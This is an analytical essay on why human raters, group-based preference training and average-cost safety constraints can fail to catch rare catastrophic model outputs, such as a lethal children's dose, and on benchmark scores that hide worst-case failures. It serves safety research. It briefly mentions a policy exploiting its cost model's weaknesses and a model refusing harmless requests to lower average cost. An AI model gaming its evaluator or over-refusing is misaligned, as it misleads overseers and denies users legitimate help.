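But the task was easy. The abnormalities differed visibly in brightness, and half of all scans contained one, so the radiologists never went long without finding something. A rater who keeps finding minor faults, such as clumsy phrasing, might stay alert in the same way, but this would help only if the rater is also looking for dangerous content.

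People also miss more targets when they know only the broad category to look for. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for anything in certain broader categories at the same time, much as a radiologist looking for one disease should also notice signs of any other. When the category targets were the rarer kind, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific ones. When the two kinds were equally common, people still missed more of the category targets. A rater usually has a similar task, watching for a broad category, "anything dangerous", while looking for more specific qualities such as clarity and tone.

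### Telling people that misses matter

By the formula above, people should lower their threshold if they treat a miss as worse. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, tested this by having people search for three targets that differed in how often they appeared. When the rarer targets earned more points towards a lottery, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. But how often a target appeared affected performance more than its reward did, and two earlier studies by other researchers reached contrary results about reward.

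Kunar and colleagues tried other kinds of motivation on people without medical training, who looked for cancers in mammograms. Emphasising the medical importance of the task reduced misses. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people search for letters but not for cancers. In another experiment, the researchers falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and they got no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. When the false feedback covered both kinds of error, misses didn't fall and false alarms still rose.

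So a warning about lethal doses would probably make raters more willing to flag a suspicious answer, without making them better at recognising one. The warning can still be worthwhile, but if raters wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, they would raise about 100 false alarms for every lethal answer from model B, and someone would have to check them.

### A failure that people have seen can still count too little

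Even if a rater notices the lethal answer, research on gambling suggests that it may not change their preference as much as it should. In the 2004 study *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students to choose between pairs of options. Half the students read the odds. The others pressed two buttons to see sample outcomes, as many times as they liked, and then chose one option for real money.

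One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble. Of those who had learned them from samples, 72% did, even though the gamble was slightly worse on average. If people judge AI models the same way, someone who reads a batch of outputs will be more forgiving of a rare failure than someone who reads a report of how often the model fails.

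Much of the difference arose because the students hadn't seen the bad outcome often enough. They typically drew only 15 samples across both options, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than the odds implied. When the rare outcome was bad, students chose the option that carried it 92% of the time if they had seen it less often than expected, and 50% of the time if they had seen it at least as often as expected.

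Researchers have argued about whether sampling error fully explains why people choose differently when they learn from samples than when they read the odds. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue against Fox and Hadar's proposal that it does. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, analysed the largest body of evidence, more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Their results support a middle position, that sampling error is the largest cause of the gap but not the only one. In 36% of the choices where people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they had never seen at least one of the possible outcomes.

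Across studies that reduced or removed sampling error, an average gap of about 15 percentage points remained, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26. Some of the methods complicate the comparison, for example by forcing people to keep sampling for longer than they wanted. Wulff and colleagues therefore also examined cases where people happened to see outcomes at close to their true frequencies. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data.

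Only this remaining gap matters for a rater who has read the lethal answer, and there is reason to expect it to be small. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing. When both options were gambles, it nearly disappeared on one measure and shrank a lot on another. Choosing between two models is more like choosing between two gambles, because both models' outputs vary in quality. The door experiment by Mason and colleagues compared a gamble with a sure thing, so it may exaggerate how tolerant raters would be.

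People can also know how common a bad outcome is and still give it too little weight. *Self-truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* cites several studies in which people overestimated how often rare events had occurred but chose as if those events were rarer. A rater might therefore correctly say that one answer in twenty was dangerous and still prefer the model that gave it.

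The position of the lethal answer in the batch could also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found that people gave more weight to recent outcomes, nine found no such effect and two found the opposite. In their own analysis, people gave recent outcomes extra weight only when they decided for themselves when to stop. A rater with a fixed batch of twenty doesn't choose when to stop, so a lethal answer near the start might count about as much as one at the end.

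### One bad item in a set

Raters who judge a batch also have to combine many impressions into one. In *Averaging Versus Adding as a Stimulus-Combination Rule in Impression Formation* (1965), the psychologist Norman Anderson asked people how much they would like a person described by a few adjectives. Two very favourable adjectives made a better impression than the same two plus two mildly favourable ones. Adding up the good points would have favoured the longer list, so people seemed to be averaging them. Similarly, mildly unfavourable adjectives softened the impression left by very unfavourable ones. If raters average in this way, a developer could soften the impression left by a lethal answer by surrounding it with merely poor ones.

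People can react more strongly to flaws when they see one set of items alone than when they compare two. In *Less Is Better* (1998), Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for sets of dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24, plus 7 more intact pieces and 9 broken ones. People who saw only one set offered about $33 for the smaller set and $23 for the larger. People who saw both offered slightly more for the larger set, presumably because they noticed that it contained everything in the smaller one. Similarly, a rater who sees only one model's batch might be put off by one bad answer, but might overlook it when the rest of the batch is visibly better than another model's. The comparison is imperfect because a buyer can throw away broken dishes, whereas a parent may follow a lethal answer.

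Other research suggests that one bad item can ruin everything around it. In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001), Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman give the example of a cockroach that makes a delicious meal inedible by touching it briefly, whereas brief contact with delicious food doesn't make a pile of cockroaches appetising. A rater who reacts this way to the painkiller answer will reject model B no matter how good its other answers are.

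How much people weigh bad behaviour also depends on the trait they are judging. In *Social Judgment and Social Memory* (1987), John Skowronski and Donal Carlston found that bad behaviour counted for more than good when people judged someone's honesty, but good performance counted for more when they judged intelligence. A single theft suggests that someone is dishonest, but intelligent people also make mistakes, so one wrong answer doesn't suggest that someone is unintelligent. A rater may therefore be quick to reject a model that seems to have deceived a user, but treat a wrong medication dose as a slip by an otherwise capable model, even though the wrong dose could do far more harm.

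Averaging and a stronger reaction to bad items are compatible, because people can average while giving bad items extra weight. Suppose a rater gives each ordinary output a weight of 1 and the lethal one a weight of *w*. With the scores from the earlier example, a batch of *n* outputs from B that includes one lethal answer makes an overall impression of

$$\frac{5.2\,(n-1) + 1 \times w}{(n-1) + w}$$

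This falls below A's 5.0 only if *w* is greater than 0.05(*n* − 1). In a batch of 20, the lethal answer needs no extra weight to pull B below A. In a batch of 100 it needs about five times the weight of an ordinary answer, and in a batch of 1,000 about fifty times. A rater who gives bad items triple weight would therefore reject B after reading 20 outputs and prefer it after reading 100, although both batches contain the same lethal answer. Only a rater for whom the failure spoils the entire batch, as a cockroach spoils a meal, would reject B at any batch size.

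### From pictures and gambles to reading

People probably also miss a larger share of terrible outputs when those outputs are rare, but there is no reason to expect a miss rate of exactly 30%. Some terrible outputs, such as a string of insults among polite answers, are far easier to see than a tumour. An extra zero in a dose is harder to spot, and a rater who doesn't know the safe dose will miss it however often it appears. Reading an output also takes longer than glancing at a picture, which gives raters more time to notice a problem but also more time to get bored.

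Prevalence is hard to compare between the experiments and rating work. One lethal answer in a batch of twenty is a prevalence of 5%, and most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed were between 2% and 5%. But a rater who goes through hundreds of batches may see one lethal answer in 10,000, and few experiments go below even 1%. The effect grew as targets became rarer within the range tested, so it may be worse for this rater, but extrapolating that trend by a factor of a hundred would be unreliable.

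In most search experiments, people must also say whether each picture contains a target before seeing the next, while a rater may read the whole batch before giving a verdict. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* suggests that this difference matters. When people are unsure about a single picture, they can fall back on how often targets have appeared so far. They may rely on this less in a continuous search, where they don't have to decide picture by picture. How often targets appear could still affect how carefully they inspect each item. A rater who gives one verdict per batch may therefore be less likely to dismiss a suspicious answer just because such answers are rare, but may still read too quickly.

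The gambling results apply less well to raters. Participants lost their own points and saw on screen exactly how many. A rater loses nothing if a model's advice poisons a stranger's child, and has to judge how bad the answer is. Having nothing to lose could make raters more tolerant than gamblers. But a child's death is so much worse than a lost point that it may provoke a stronger reaction than any gambling experiment would.

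None of these experiments asked people to judge batches of AI text. A fairly simple experiment could test whether raters miss a failure or notice it but give it too little weight. Raters would compare twenty medical answers from each of two models and say which model they prefer. The second model's answers would be slightly better, except that one group would see a lethal dose in one of them. A second group would see the same answer with a safe dose. A third would see the lethal version with a highlighted warning, to make sure they noticed it.

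If the second and third groups preferred the second model equally often, raters would be giving the lethal answer no weight even when they knew about it. If only the third group turned against the model, the problem would be that raters miss the lethal answer. After giving their verdict, raters would also say, without looking at the answers again, whether they remembered anything dangerous. Repeating the test with batches of 100 would show whether extra ordinary answers make the failure count for less, as they would if raters average, or whether it still turns raters against the whole batch.

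The experiment would need about 175 raters per group to have a good chance of detecting a 15-point difference in preferences. Each rater should see only one lethal answer, after many batches without any. A second lethal answer would reveal the experiment's purpose, and such answers would no longer be rare.

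## How does training on human feedback average severe harm away?

A rater who misses or forgives a lethal answer gives one wrong verdict. Developers train models on thousands of verdicts, and some training methods average over responses again, so a model can learn from a lethal answer as if it were a good one. This can happen when developers train on comparisons between groups of responses, or when they limit only the average harm across responses.

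### Learning from groups of responses

Developers can train on raters' choices without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form: each response's probability is its probability under the reference policy times $e^{r/\tau}$, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

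The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*, written *u*(*y*) below. It is high if the policy makes a response much more likely than the reference policy does. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts the raters' choices. The constant cancels because the formula depends only on differences between rewards.

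Wang and colleagues extended DPO to groups so that they could train models on properties like variety. Their multi-sample DPO (mDPO) takes a preferred group of *k* responses, *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, and a rejected group, *l*₁ to *l*ₖ, and puts the mean implicit reward of each group where DPO has the implicit reward of one response. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} u(w_i) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u(l_j)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

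The mean comes from how models produce text. A model draws its responses independently, so the probability of a group is the product of its responses' probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is a sum. Wang and colleagues divide this sum by *k* so that the size of the group doesn't affect the result. A rater may well judge a group by its worst member, but this loss cannot represent that judgment.

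They also adapt identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap between two implicit rewards instead of an ever larger one. Their version, mIPO, squares the difference between the target gap and the actual gap between the group means. Small samples inflate this squared difference, so they subtract a correction based on how much the implicit rewards vary within each group, not on how much the responses vary in harm. On average, the corrected loss depends only on the group means.

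### One lethal answer in the preferred group

Suppose the preferred group contains five answers about children's medicines, one of them lethal, and the rejected group contains five correct but stiff answers. Differentiating the loss shows that training pushes up the log-probability of every preferred answer by the same amount:

$$\frac{\tau}{k}\,\big(1 - \sigma(\bar u_w - \bar u_l)\big)$$

Here $\bar u_w$ and $\bar u_l$ are the two group means. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both means are zero. Training therefore pushes the lethal answer and the four good ones up by τ/10 each, and pushes the five safe answers in the rejected group down by the same amount. If a rater had instead rejected the lethal answer in favour of a single stiff one, ordinary DPO would have pushed the lethal answer down by τ/2, five times as hard.

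A rater who averages scores would rarely prefer this group. With four answers at 5.2 and one at 1, its mean is 4.36, compared with 5.0 for the stiff answers. To make up for the lethal answer, the other four would have to score 1 point higher than the stiff answers instead of 0.2. The rater might still prefer the group if they missed the lethal dose.

A lethal answer could also be labelled as preferred without any rater judging it. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues collected five responses per prompt from each of Llama 3-70B and the smaller Llama 3-8B, and always labelled the larger model's group as preferred. Under this rule, any lethal answer from the larger model would be in the preferred group.

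When people judge the groups, their errors partly cancel over many comparisons. At the start of training, a win pushes a lethal answer up as hard as a loss pushes it down, so lethal answers become less likely overall if the groups containing them lose more than half the time. This happens, for example, if raters notice 70% of lethal answers and reject every group in which they notice one. But with groups of five, each rejection pushes the lethal answer down only a fifth as hard as rejecting it in a one-to-one comparison would, and it pushes the four harmless answers down just as hard as the lethal one.

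### Bigger groups make the higher average win

Wang and colleagues support labelling by source with a short mathematical remark. If two models' outputs have bounded scores and the first model has the higher mean, the chance that *k* outputs from the first model have a higher total score than *k* from the second approximately increases with *k*, and it approaches 1 as *k* grows. They conclude that a comparison between groups is more likely to be "correct" than one between single responses.

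A result counts as correct here if it favours the model with the higher mean score. On the seven-point scale, that is model B, even with its lethal answers counted. If ordinary scores have a standard deviation of one point, B beats A in 56% of comparisons between single answers, 62% between groups of five and 92% between groups of 100.

As with small test batches, scoring lethal answers according to their true severity doesn't fix this. If each one subtracts 20,000 points, A has the higher mean, yet it wins 44% of comparisons between single responses and only about 9% of comparisons between groups of 100. This is because B's groups rarely contain a lethal answer, and averaging makes B's small lead on ordinary answers easier to see. A wins more than half the time only when groups exceed about 6,900 responses. The remark does say "approximately", and it holds in the limit of large groups, but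 when a loss is rare and very large, enlarging a group from one response to 100 makes the comparison less likely to be correct.

### What group training achieved

Wang and colleagues' method did well at its intended purpose, which was not to reduce rare harms. Language models asked for a random number tend to favour certain ones, and Llama 3-8B strongly favoured 7. The researchers built about 3,000 pairs of groups of numbers in which the preferred group was spread evenly over the requested range and the rejected one wasn't. Training on these pairs lowers the probability of numbers that appear more often in rejected groups than in preferred ones. On 100 test prompts, mDPO gave a more even spread than DPO 80% of the time, and mIPO beat IPO 95% of the time.

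The image experiments used pictures of people in 50 occupations, with preferred groups that covered two genders and three races. The index of variety is 0 if all pictures fall into one category and rises as the mix becomes more even. For gender, it was 0.11 for the original model, 0.28 with DPO and 0.35 with mDPO. In fiction writing, training on groups of five raised the quality score from 10.6 to 11.5 out of 14, and the stories were spread more evenly across genres.

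Groups also helped when labels were unreliable. The larger Llama model is better on average but not on every prompt, so labelling by source sometimes marks the worse response as preferred. With these labels, training on groups of two or three beat training on single responses. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge a fifth of the data instead, as a stand-in for labels without errors. With GPT-4o's labels, groups had no real advantage, and models did clearly better than those trained on the original labels. If developers can afford to have someone judge each response, that seems to help more than using larger groups.

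The experiment also shows a problem with treating such disagreements as noise. Suppose the larger model wins on four prompts but gives a lethal answer on the fifth, where the smaller model's answer is safe. A label that favours the larger model is wrong on the fifth prompt. Averaging makes training less sensitive to errors like this by giving less weight to the one comparison that would have revealed the danger.

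### Newer group methods

Several later methods keep the groups but change how much each response counts. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested four group losses under the same conditions, including one based on the group mean. The paper gives a formula for the push each preferred response receives, which can be used to compare how the losses would treat a lethal answer.

Suppose that, partway through training, the four good answers in a preferred group have an implicit reward of 1, the lethal answer has −1 and the rejected answers have 0. The group-mean loss still pushes all five preferred answers up equally, including the lethal one. A loss that averages over all pairs of preferred and rejected responses pushes the lethal answer up 2.7 times as hard as the good ones, because it has the lowest reward relative to the rejected answers. The loss in *Multi-Preference Optimization*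 (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) also pushes the lethal answer up, but only about a seventh as hard as the good ones, because it gives more weight to responses whose probability has already risen.

Leng and colleagues found little difference in performance between the losses, but they tested mathematics, reasoning, coding and following instructions, not harmful answers. A 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 48.5 when trained on single pairs and between 50.9 and 52.0 when trained on groups. A 32-billion-parameter model also improved with groups, but a 4-billion-parameter model gained nothing on average. The 7-billion-parameter model's gains levelled off at around eight responses per group.

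They also found that the implicit rewards of preferred responses can fall during training, even though the loss pushes them up relative to those of rejected responses. A model can lower the loss by making both groups less likely, as long as the rejected group falls further. To prevent this, developers often add a term that directly rewards the model for reproducing the preferred responses. This term made training more stable and improved results, and Wang and colleagues used a similar one in their random-number experiment. But if the preferred group includes a lethal answer, the term trains the model to imitate it.

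A model can be trained on groups of responses without anyone judging a group as a whole. Leng and colleagues used a reward model to score each response separately, then put the highest-scoring responses in the preferred group and the lowest-scoring ones in the rejected group. In their mathematics experiment, a program checked each final answer. A lethal answer would enter the preferred group only if the reward model or the program misjudged that answer.

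A weighted version of Gupta and colleagues' method makes more use of separate scores. It rejects responses that score at or below the mean for their prompt and gives extra weight to those furthest from the mean. If four answers score 5.2 and a lethal one scores 1, the mean is 4.36, so the method rejects the lethal answer, which is four times as far from the mean as each of the others. mDPO does nearly the reverse with the same five answers. The weighted method still needs a reward model that can detect the lethal dose, and it can't act on an answer that isn't sampled.

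Other recent work shows that the effect of grouping outputs depends on its purpose. *DGPO* (2026) trains models to solve mathematical problems both forwards and backwards, and replaces the group mean with a smooth version of the maximum, so the best-scoring solutions count most. That suits problems where one good solution is enough, but for safety a developer would want something closer to the minimum. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) joins several answers into one long text and trains the model to prefer texts whose answers have the same meaning but different wording. The loss applies to the whole text, so training would reward a bad answer inside a preferred text along with the rest.

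### Limiting average harm

A more direct way to make a model safer is to measure harm separately and limit it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asks raters to mark each response as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 categories of harm. The raters then compare pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Raters agreed with each other 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about safety, but only 62% when they had to give one overall preference. Separate questions also prevent a response's friendly tone from making up for a recommendation of a lethal dose when raters compare it with another response.

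The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model *R*. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels train a *cost model* *C*, which scores how harmful a response is. The labels fix the zero point, so that harmful responses should have positive costs and safe ones negative costs. Dai and colleagues first write down the goal they actually want, which is to make the average reward as high as possible while

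$$C(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y \text{ the model can give}$$

Because it is hard to guarantee this for every possible response with reinforcement learning, they replace it with a limit on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

Developers can use the number *d* to require a lower average. To enforce the limit, they train the policy to maximise the average of *R* − λ*C*, where λ is the weight on harm. The training program raises λ when the average of *C* is too high and lowers it when the average is low enough, so developers don't have to guess the right weight. In tests with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and moderate weights did worse than the adjustable one.

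Safe RLHF reduces common kinds of harm. Dai and colleagues trained the language model Alpaca-7B in three rounds, and from the second round they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that people marked as harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. Raters also found the final model more helpful than the original.

The limit on average cost is still common. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) says that many earlier works use it as a relaxed version of the safety problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same constraint but balances reward against cost while the model generates its response, without changing the model's weights.

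### Safe responses can pay for unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a limit on average cost allows "safety compensation". Suppose a model answers two prompts, and the costs are −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes although the second response is unsafe. With these costs, it would still pass if two thirds of its responses were unsafe, because one response at −10 offsets two at +5.

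Compensation can also make a model worse for ordinary users. A model can lower the average by making already safe responses more cautious, for instance by refusing harmless requests. It then becomes less helpful on those prompts without becoming safer on the dangerous ones.

Peng and colleagues tested whether this happens in training. They began with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit didn't make it safer. This is expected, because once the average is within the limit, λ can fall and training can focus on helpfulness. Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), reduced the number of unsafe responses from the same starting point. They found similar results for a model whose average cost started near zero.

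RePO replaces each cost with max(*C*, 0), so safe responses count as zero and cannot offset harmful ones. In the two-prompt example, the average of the rectified costs is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, which is above zero, so the model no longer passes. Within each training batch, safe responses contribute only to helpfulness, and unsafe ones contribute a mixture of reward and cost. The weight λ never falls, and it can rise only to a maximum that the developer sets.

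Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. For Alpaca-7B, they used a Safe RLHF model that was already public. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained with both methods themselves.

| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Unsafe, by cost model | Unsafe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
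| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama3.2-3B shows compensation clearly, with an average cost well below zero even though nearly a quarter of its responses are unsafe. For Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO reach similar average costs, but Safe RLHF leaves more than twice as many unsafe responses. RePO also made both models slightly more helpful by the reward model's scores, so the extra safety doesn't seem to have come from refusing more.

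The two right-hand columns differ a lot, only partly because GPT-4 mostly judged responses to different prompts. The costs in the table come from the kind of cost model that Peng and colleagues also used in training, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's weaknesses would look safer than it is. GPT-4 is a more independent check. It also favours RePO, but marks more than a quarter of RePO's responses as unsafe.

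### Rectified costs are still averages

RePO stops safe responses from offsetting harmful ones, but a rare harm can still have little effect on the average. If one response in 10,000 is lethal and its cost is 20, it adds only 0.002 to the average rectified cost. In theory this doesn't matter, because Peng and colleagues prove that RePO matches the original limit on every response if λ can grow without bound, which lets the penalty for any positive average grow without bound too.

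In practice λ has a maximum, and training uses small batches. A batch of 100 responses has a 99% chance of containing no lethal answer. If it contains no other unsafe responses either, λ doesn't change and training works on helpfulness alone. When a lethal answer does appear, RePO divides its contribution by 1 + λ to keep it on the same scale as the others. A very large λ therefore makes training ignore how helpful the lethal answer was, but doesn't give that answer the weight of thousands of ordinary ones. RePO is best suited to the problem that Peng and colleagues tested, in which unsafe responses are common and the average hides them.

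A large enough cost for lethal answers would help both methods, but cost models don't produce such scores. If model B's ordinary answers cost −10, each lethal answer would have to cost about 100,000 for the model to fail Safe RLHF's average limit. Training does almost nothing to push scores that high. Once the cost model scores a harmful response at +10, the remaining loss from that response's safety label is about 0.00005, so raising the score further barely reduces the loss. The comparisons add little, for the same reason that Bradley–Terry rewards can't distinguish large gaps from enormous ones.

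*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) criticises these cost models for another reason. Five responses to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and comparisons grow faster than labels as responses are added. The comparisons can then outweigh the labels, and a safe response can get a positive cost just because the others are even safer. In one of the paper's examples, advice to call a locksmith scores as unsafe, apparently because it mentions lock-picking.

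Their own cost model learns only from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, and its scores run from 0 to 1. A safe response can't have a cost far below zero, which largely prevents safe responses from offsetting harmful ones in the average. But like a seven-point scale, the model also caps how severe a response can be rated, so lethal answers at a rate of one in 10,000 add at most 0.0001 to the average.

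Pandit and colleagues also apply a penalty only above the limit, but they average the costs before applying the cut-off, whereas RePO applies the cut-off to each response before averaging. With costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, averaging first gives a penalty of max(−2.5, 0) = 0, while RePO gives (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. Pandit and colleagues say that their method enforces safety on average, not for each response. They argue that a limit on every response would make training brittle, because training would then depend on the single worst violation.

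In theory, there is a simple way to meet the original limit, which is to take the policy that RLHF would otherwise produce, set the probability of every unsafe response to zero and rescale the rest. Kim, Kim and colleagues return to this goal with SafeDPO, which trains a policy directly from preference data without the separate models that Safe RLHF needs. Their equations show that the goal doesn't have to be an average. But a developer still has to find out which responses are unsafe, and training on a sample can't directly show which of the responses missing from it are lethal.

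### More certainty about an average

Safe RLHF aims for a low average cost but doesn't guarantee one. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical guarantee. They set aside some prompts for a final safety test and train on the others, with a deliberately pessimistic limit:

$$\text{average cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation of the cost} \le \text{threshold}$$

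The multiplier *K* is larger when developers want more confidence and smaller when each training batch contains more responses. After training, the model answers the prompts that the researchers set aside. They use the costs of these answers to calculate an upper confidence limit for the true average cost, and they release the model only if this limit is low enough. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found", and developers can keep their old model. If the test's assumptions hold, the chance of releasing a model whose true average cost is too high is at most δ, which developers choose in advance.

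In 30 training runs with δ set to 10%, the method never returned a model that was unsafe by this definition. This is consistent with the guarantee but doesn't establish a failure rate much below 10%, because a method that failed 9% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all 30 runs. In another experiment, with one run at each of five thresholds, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 judged the new method's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

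The guarantee makes developers more certain about the average, but very safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. Suppose half of a model's responses score −10 for harm and half score +5, where a positive score means the response is unsafe. In a safety test on 4,000 prompts, the number Chittepu and colleagues set aside in one experiment, the upper limit on the average score at 90% confidence would be about −2.35. The model would pass a threshold of zero even though half of its responses are unsafe.

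The pessimistic limit used in training gives some protection, because a mixture of very safe and unsafe responses has a large standard deviation. With batches of 128 responses and the settings Chittepu and colleagues recommend, *K* would be about 0.5. The model above would then score −2.5 + 0.5 × 7.5, or about +1.2, and fail. With batches of 10,000, *K* would be about 0.09 and the same model would pass. The protection is a side effect of uncertainty about the average, so it disappears as larger batches improve the estimate.

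The threshold itself is also a problem, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to set the zero point. Comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so nothing in the data makes zero the boundary between safe and harmful. A model can meet the threshold with high confidence without anyone knowing how harmful a response at the threshold would be.

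Rare catastrophes can undermine even the guarantee about the average. The test assumes that the average of the sampled costs follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for large samples unless a few rare values dominate. Suppose model B's ordinary answers have a cost of about −10, and a cost model somehow gave each lethal answer a cost that reflected its harm, say 200,000. B's true average would be about +10, so B should fail. But 67% of tests on 4,000 prompts would contain no lethal answer, and B would pass nearly all of those, even though the test is supposed to have an error rate of 10%.

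Chittepu and colleagues mention an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a bell curve but requires knowing the highest and lowest possible cost. If costs can reach 200,000, this method adds about 3,400 to the average in a test on 4,000 prompts, so even a perfectly safe model with an average of −10 would fail. That model would need about 460 million test responses to pass. The bell-curve test needs far fewer because it in effect assumes that the sample already represents the worst responses. A successor, RAD, limits the distribution of costs instead of only the average.

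The guarantee also applies only while users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues note that people may later send more of the harmful prompts that training seldom included, or disguise such prompts with new wording. If questions about children's medicines made up one prompt in 1,000 during the test and one in ten after release, a model that gives lethal answers only to such questions would give them 100 times as often.

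## What do benchmark scores and release tests leave out?

Developers test a trained model before they release it, which gives them another chance to catch a lethal answer. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), these tests inform whether Anthropic releases a model, which safeguards it adds and what its next round of safety training focuses on. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

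Two models can get the same score even when one model's worst answers are far worse than the other's. Suppose models C and D each answer 1,000 health questions, 100 in each of ten categories. Both give acceptable answers to 90% of the questions, and both win 60% of their comparisons with a third model. Model C's failures are all vague answers, about ten in each category. Model D fails on 55 questions about children's medicines but on only five in each of the other categories. Two of its failures recommend a lethal dose, and the rest are vague.

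Both models have a mean score of 90%, because every failure counts as one missed question, regardless of its content or category. Their win rates are also equal, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. A model can even win every comparison by being slightly less dangerous than a very dangerous rival.

A leaderboard rating compresses the results further. In the Elo system, a model that wins a share *W* of its comparisons with an opponent is rated about 400 log₁₀(*W*/(1 − *W*)) points above it, so C and D would both be about 70 points above the third model. A model that lost every comparison about children's medicines but won two thirds of the others would get the same 70 points, and nobody could detect the weak category from the rating.

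### Four scores that tell the models apart

Researchers who test agents often give a model the same task several times and count the task only if every attempt succeeds. They call this score passᵏ, where *k* is the number of attempts. If $q_x$ is the chance that one attempt at task *x* succeeds, and attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } q_x^{\,k}$$

A model with a 90% chance of success on every task succeeds on all eight of eight attempts only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The pass@k metric is much easier to score well on, because it counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds.

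Testers who care about harm can ask how many questions produce any harmful answer in *k* attempts. If $h_x$ is the chance that a single answer to question *x* is harmful, this share is

$$\text{average over questions of } 1 - (1-h_x)^k$$

They can also report the lowest of the category averages. Writing $\bar s_g$ for the average score in category *g*, the worst-category score is

$$\min_g \; \bar s_g$$

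In an example from Anthropic, a set of customer-support tests might cover refunds, cancellations and escalations. The worst-category score would be the agent's score on whichever of these it handles worst.

The most direct way to include severity is to give each kind of failure a cost. If $f_j$ is the share of answers at severity level *j* and $w_j$ is the cost of one such answer, the average cost per answer is

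$$\sum_j w_j f_j$$

To compare C and D, suppose a vague answer loses 1 point and a lethal one loses 1,000. Suppose also that C fails at random, on different questions each time, while D gives the same answers on every attempt.

| Score | Model C | Model D | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 90% | 90% | tie |
| Questions with all 8 attempts acceptable | 43% | 90% | D |
| Questions with a lethal answer in 8 attempts | 0% | 0.2% | C |
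| Worst category | 90% | 45% | C |
| Average cost per answer | 0.1 | 2.1 | C |

D looks twice as good as C on the all-attempts score, although only D recommends lethal doses. This score measures inconsistency, so it penalises C for being unpredictable but doesn't penalise D further for failing in the same way every time. The worst-category score measures how concentrated the failures are, and D would do badly on it even if all its failures were vague. A count of questions with a harmful answer reflects severity only when someone decides what counts as harmful. Only the average cost distinguishes a bad answer from a much worse one.

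### How consistent are current agents?

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or refunding part of an order, and gave each model 20 attempts per task. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, at 66.5% of attempts, and succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts, but in all 20 on only 17.6% of tasks.

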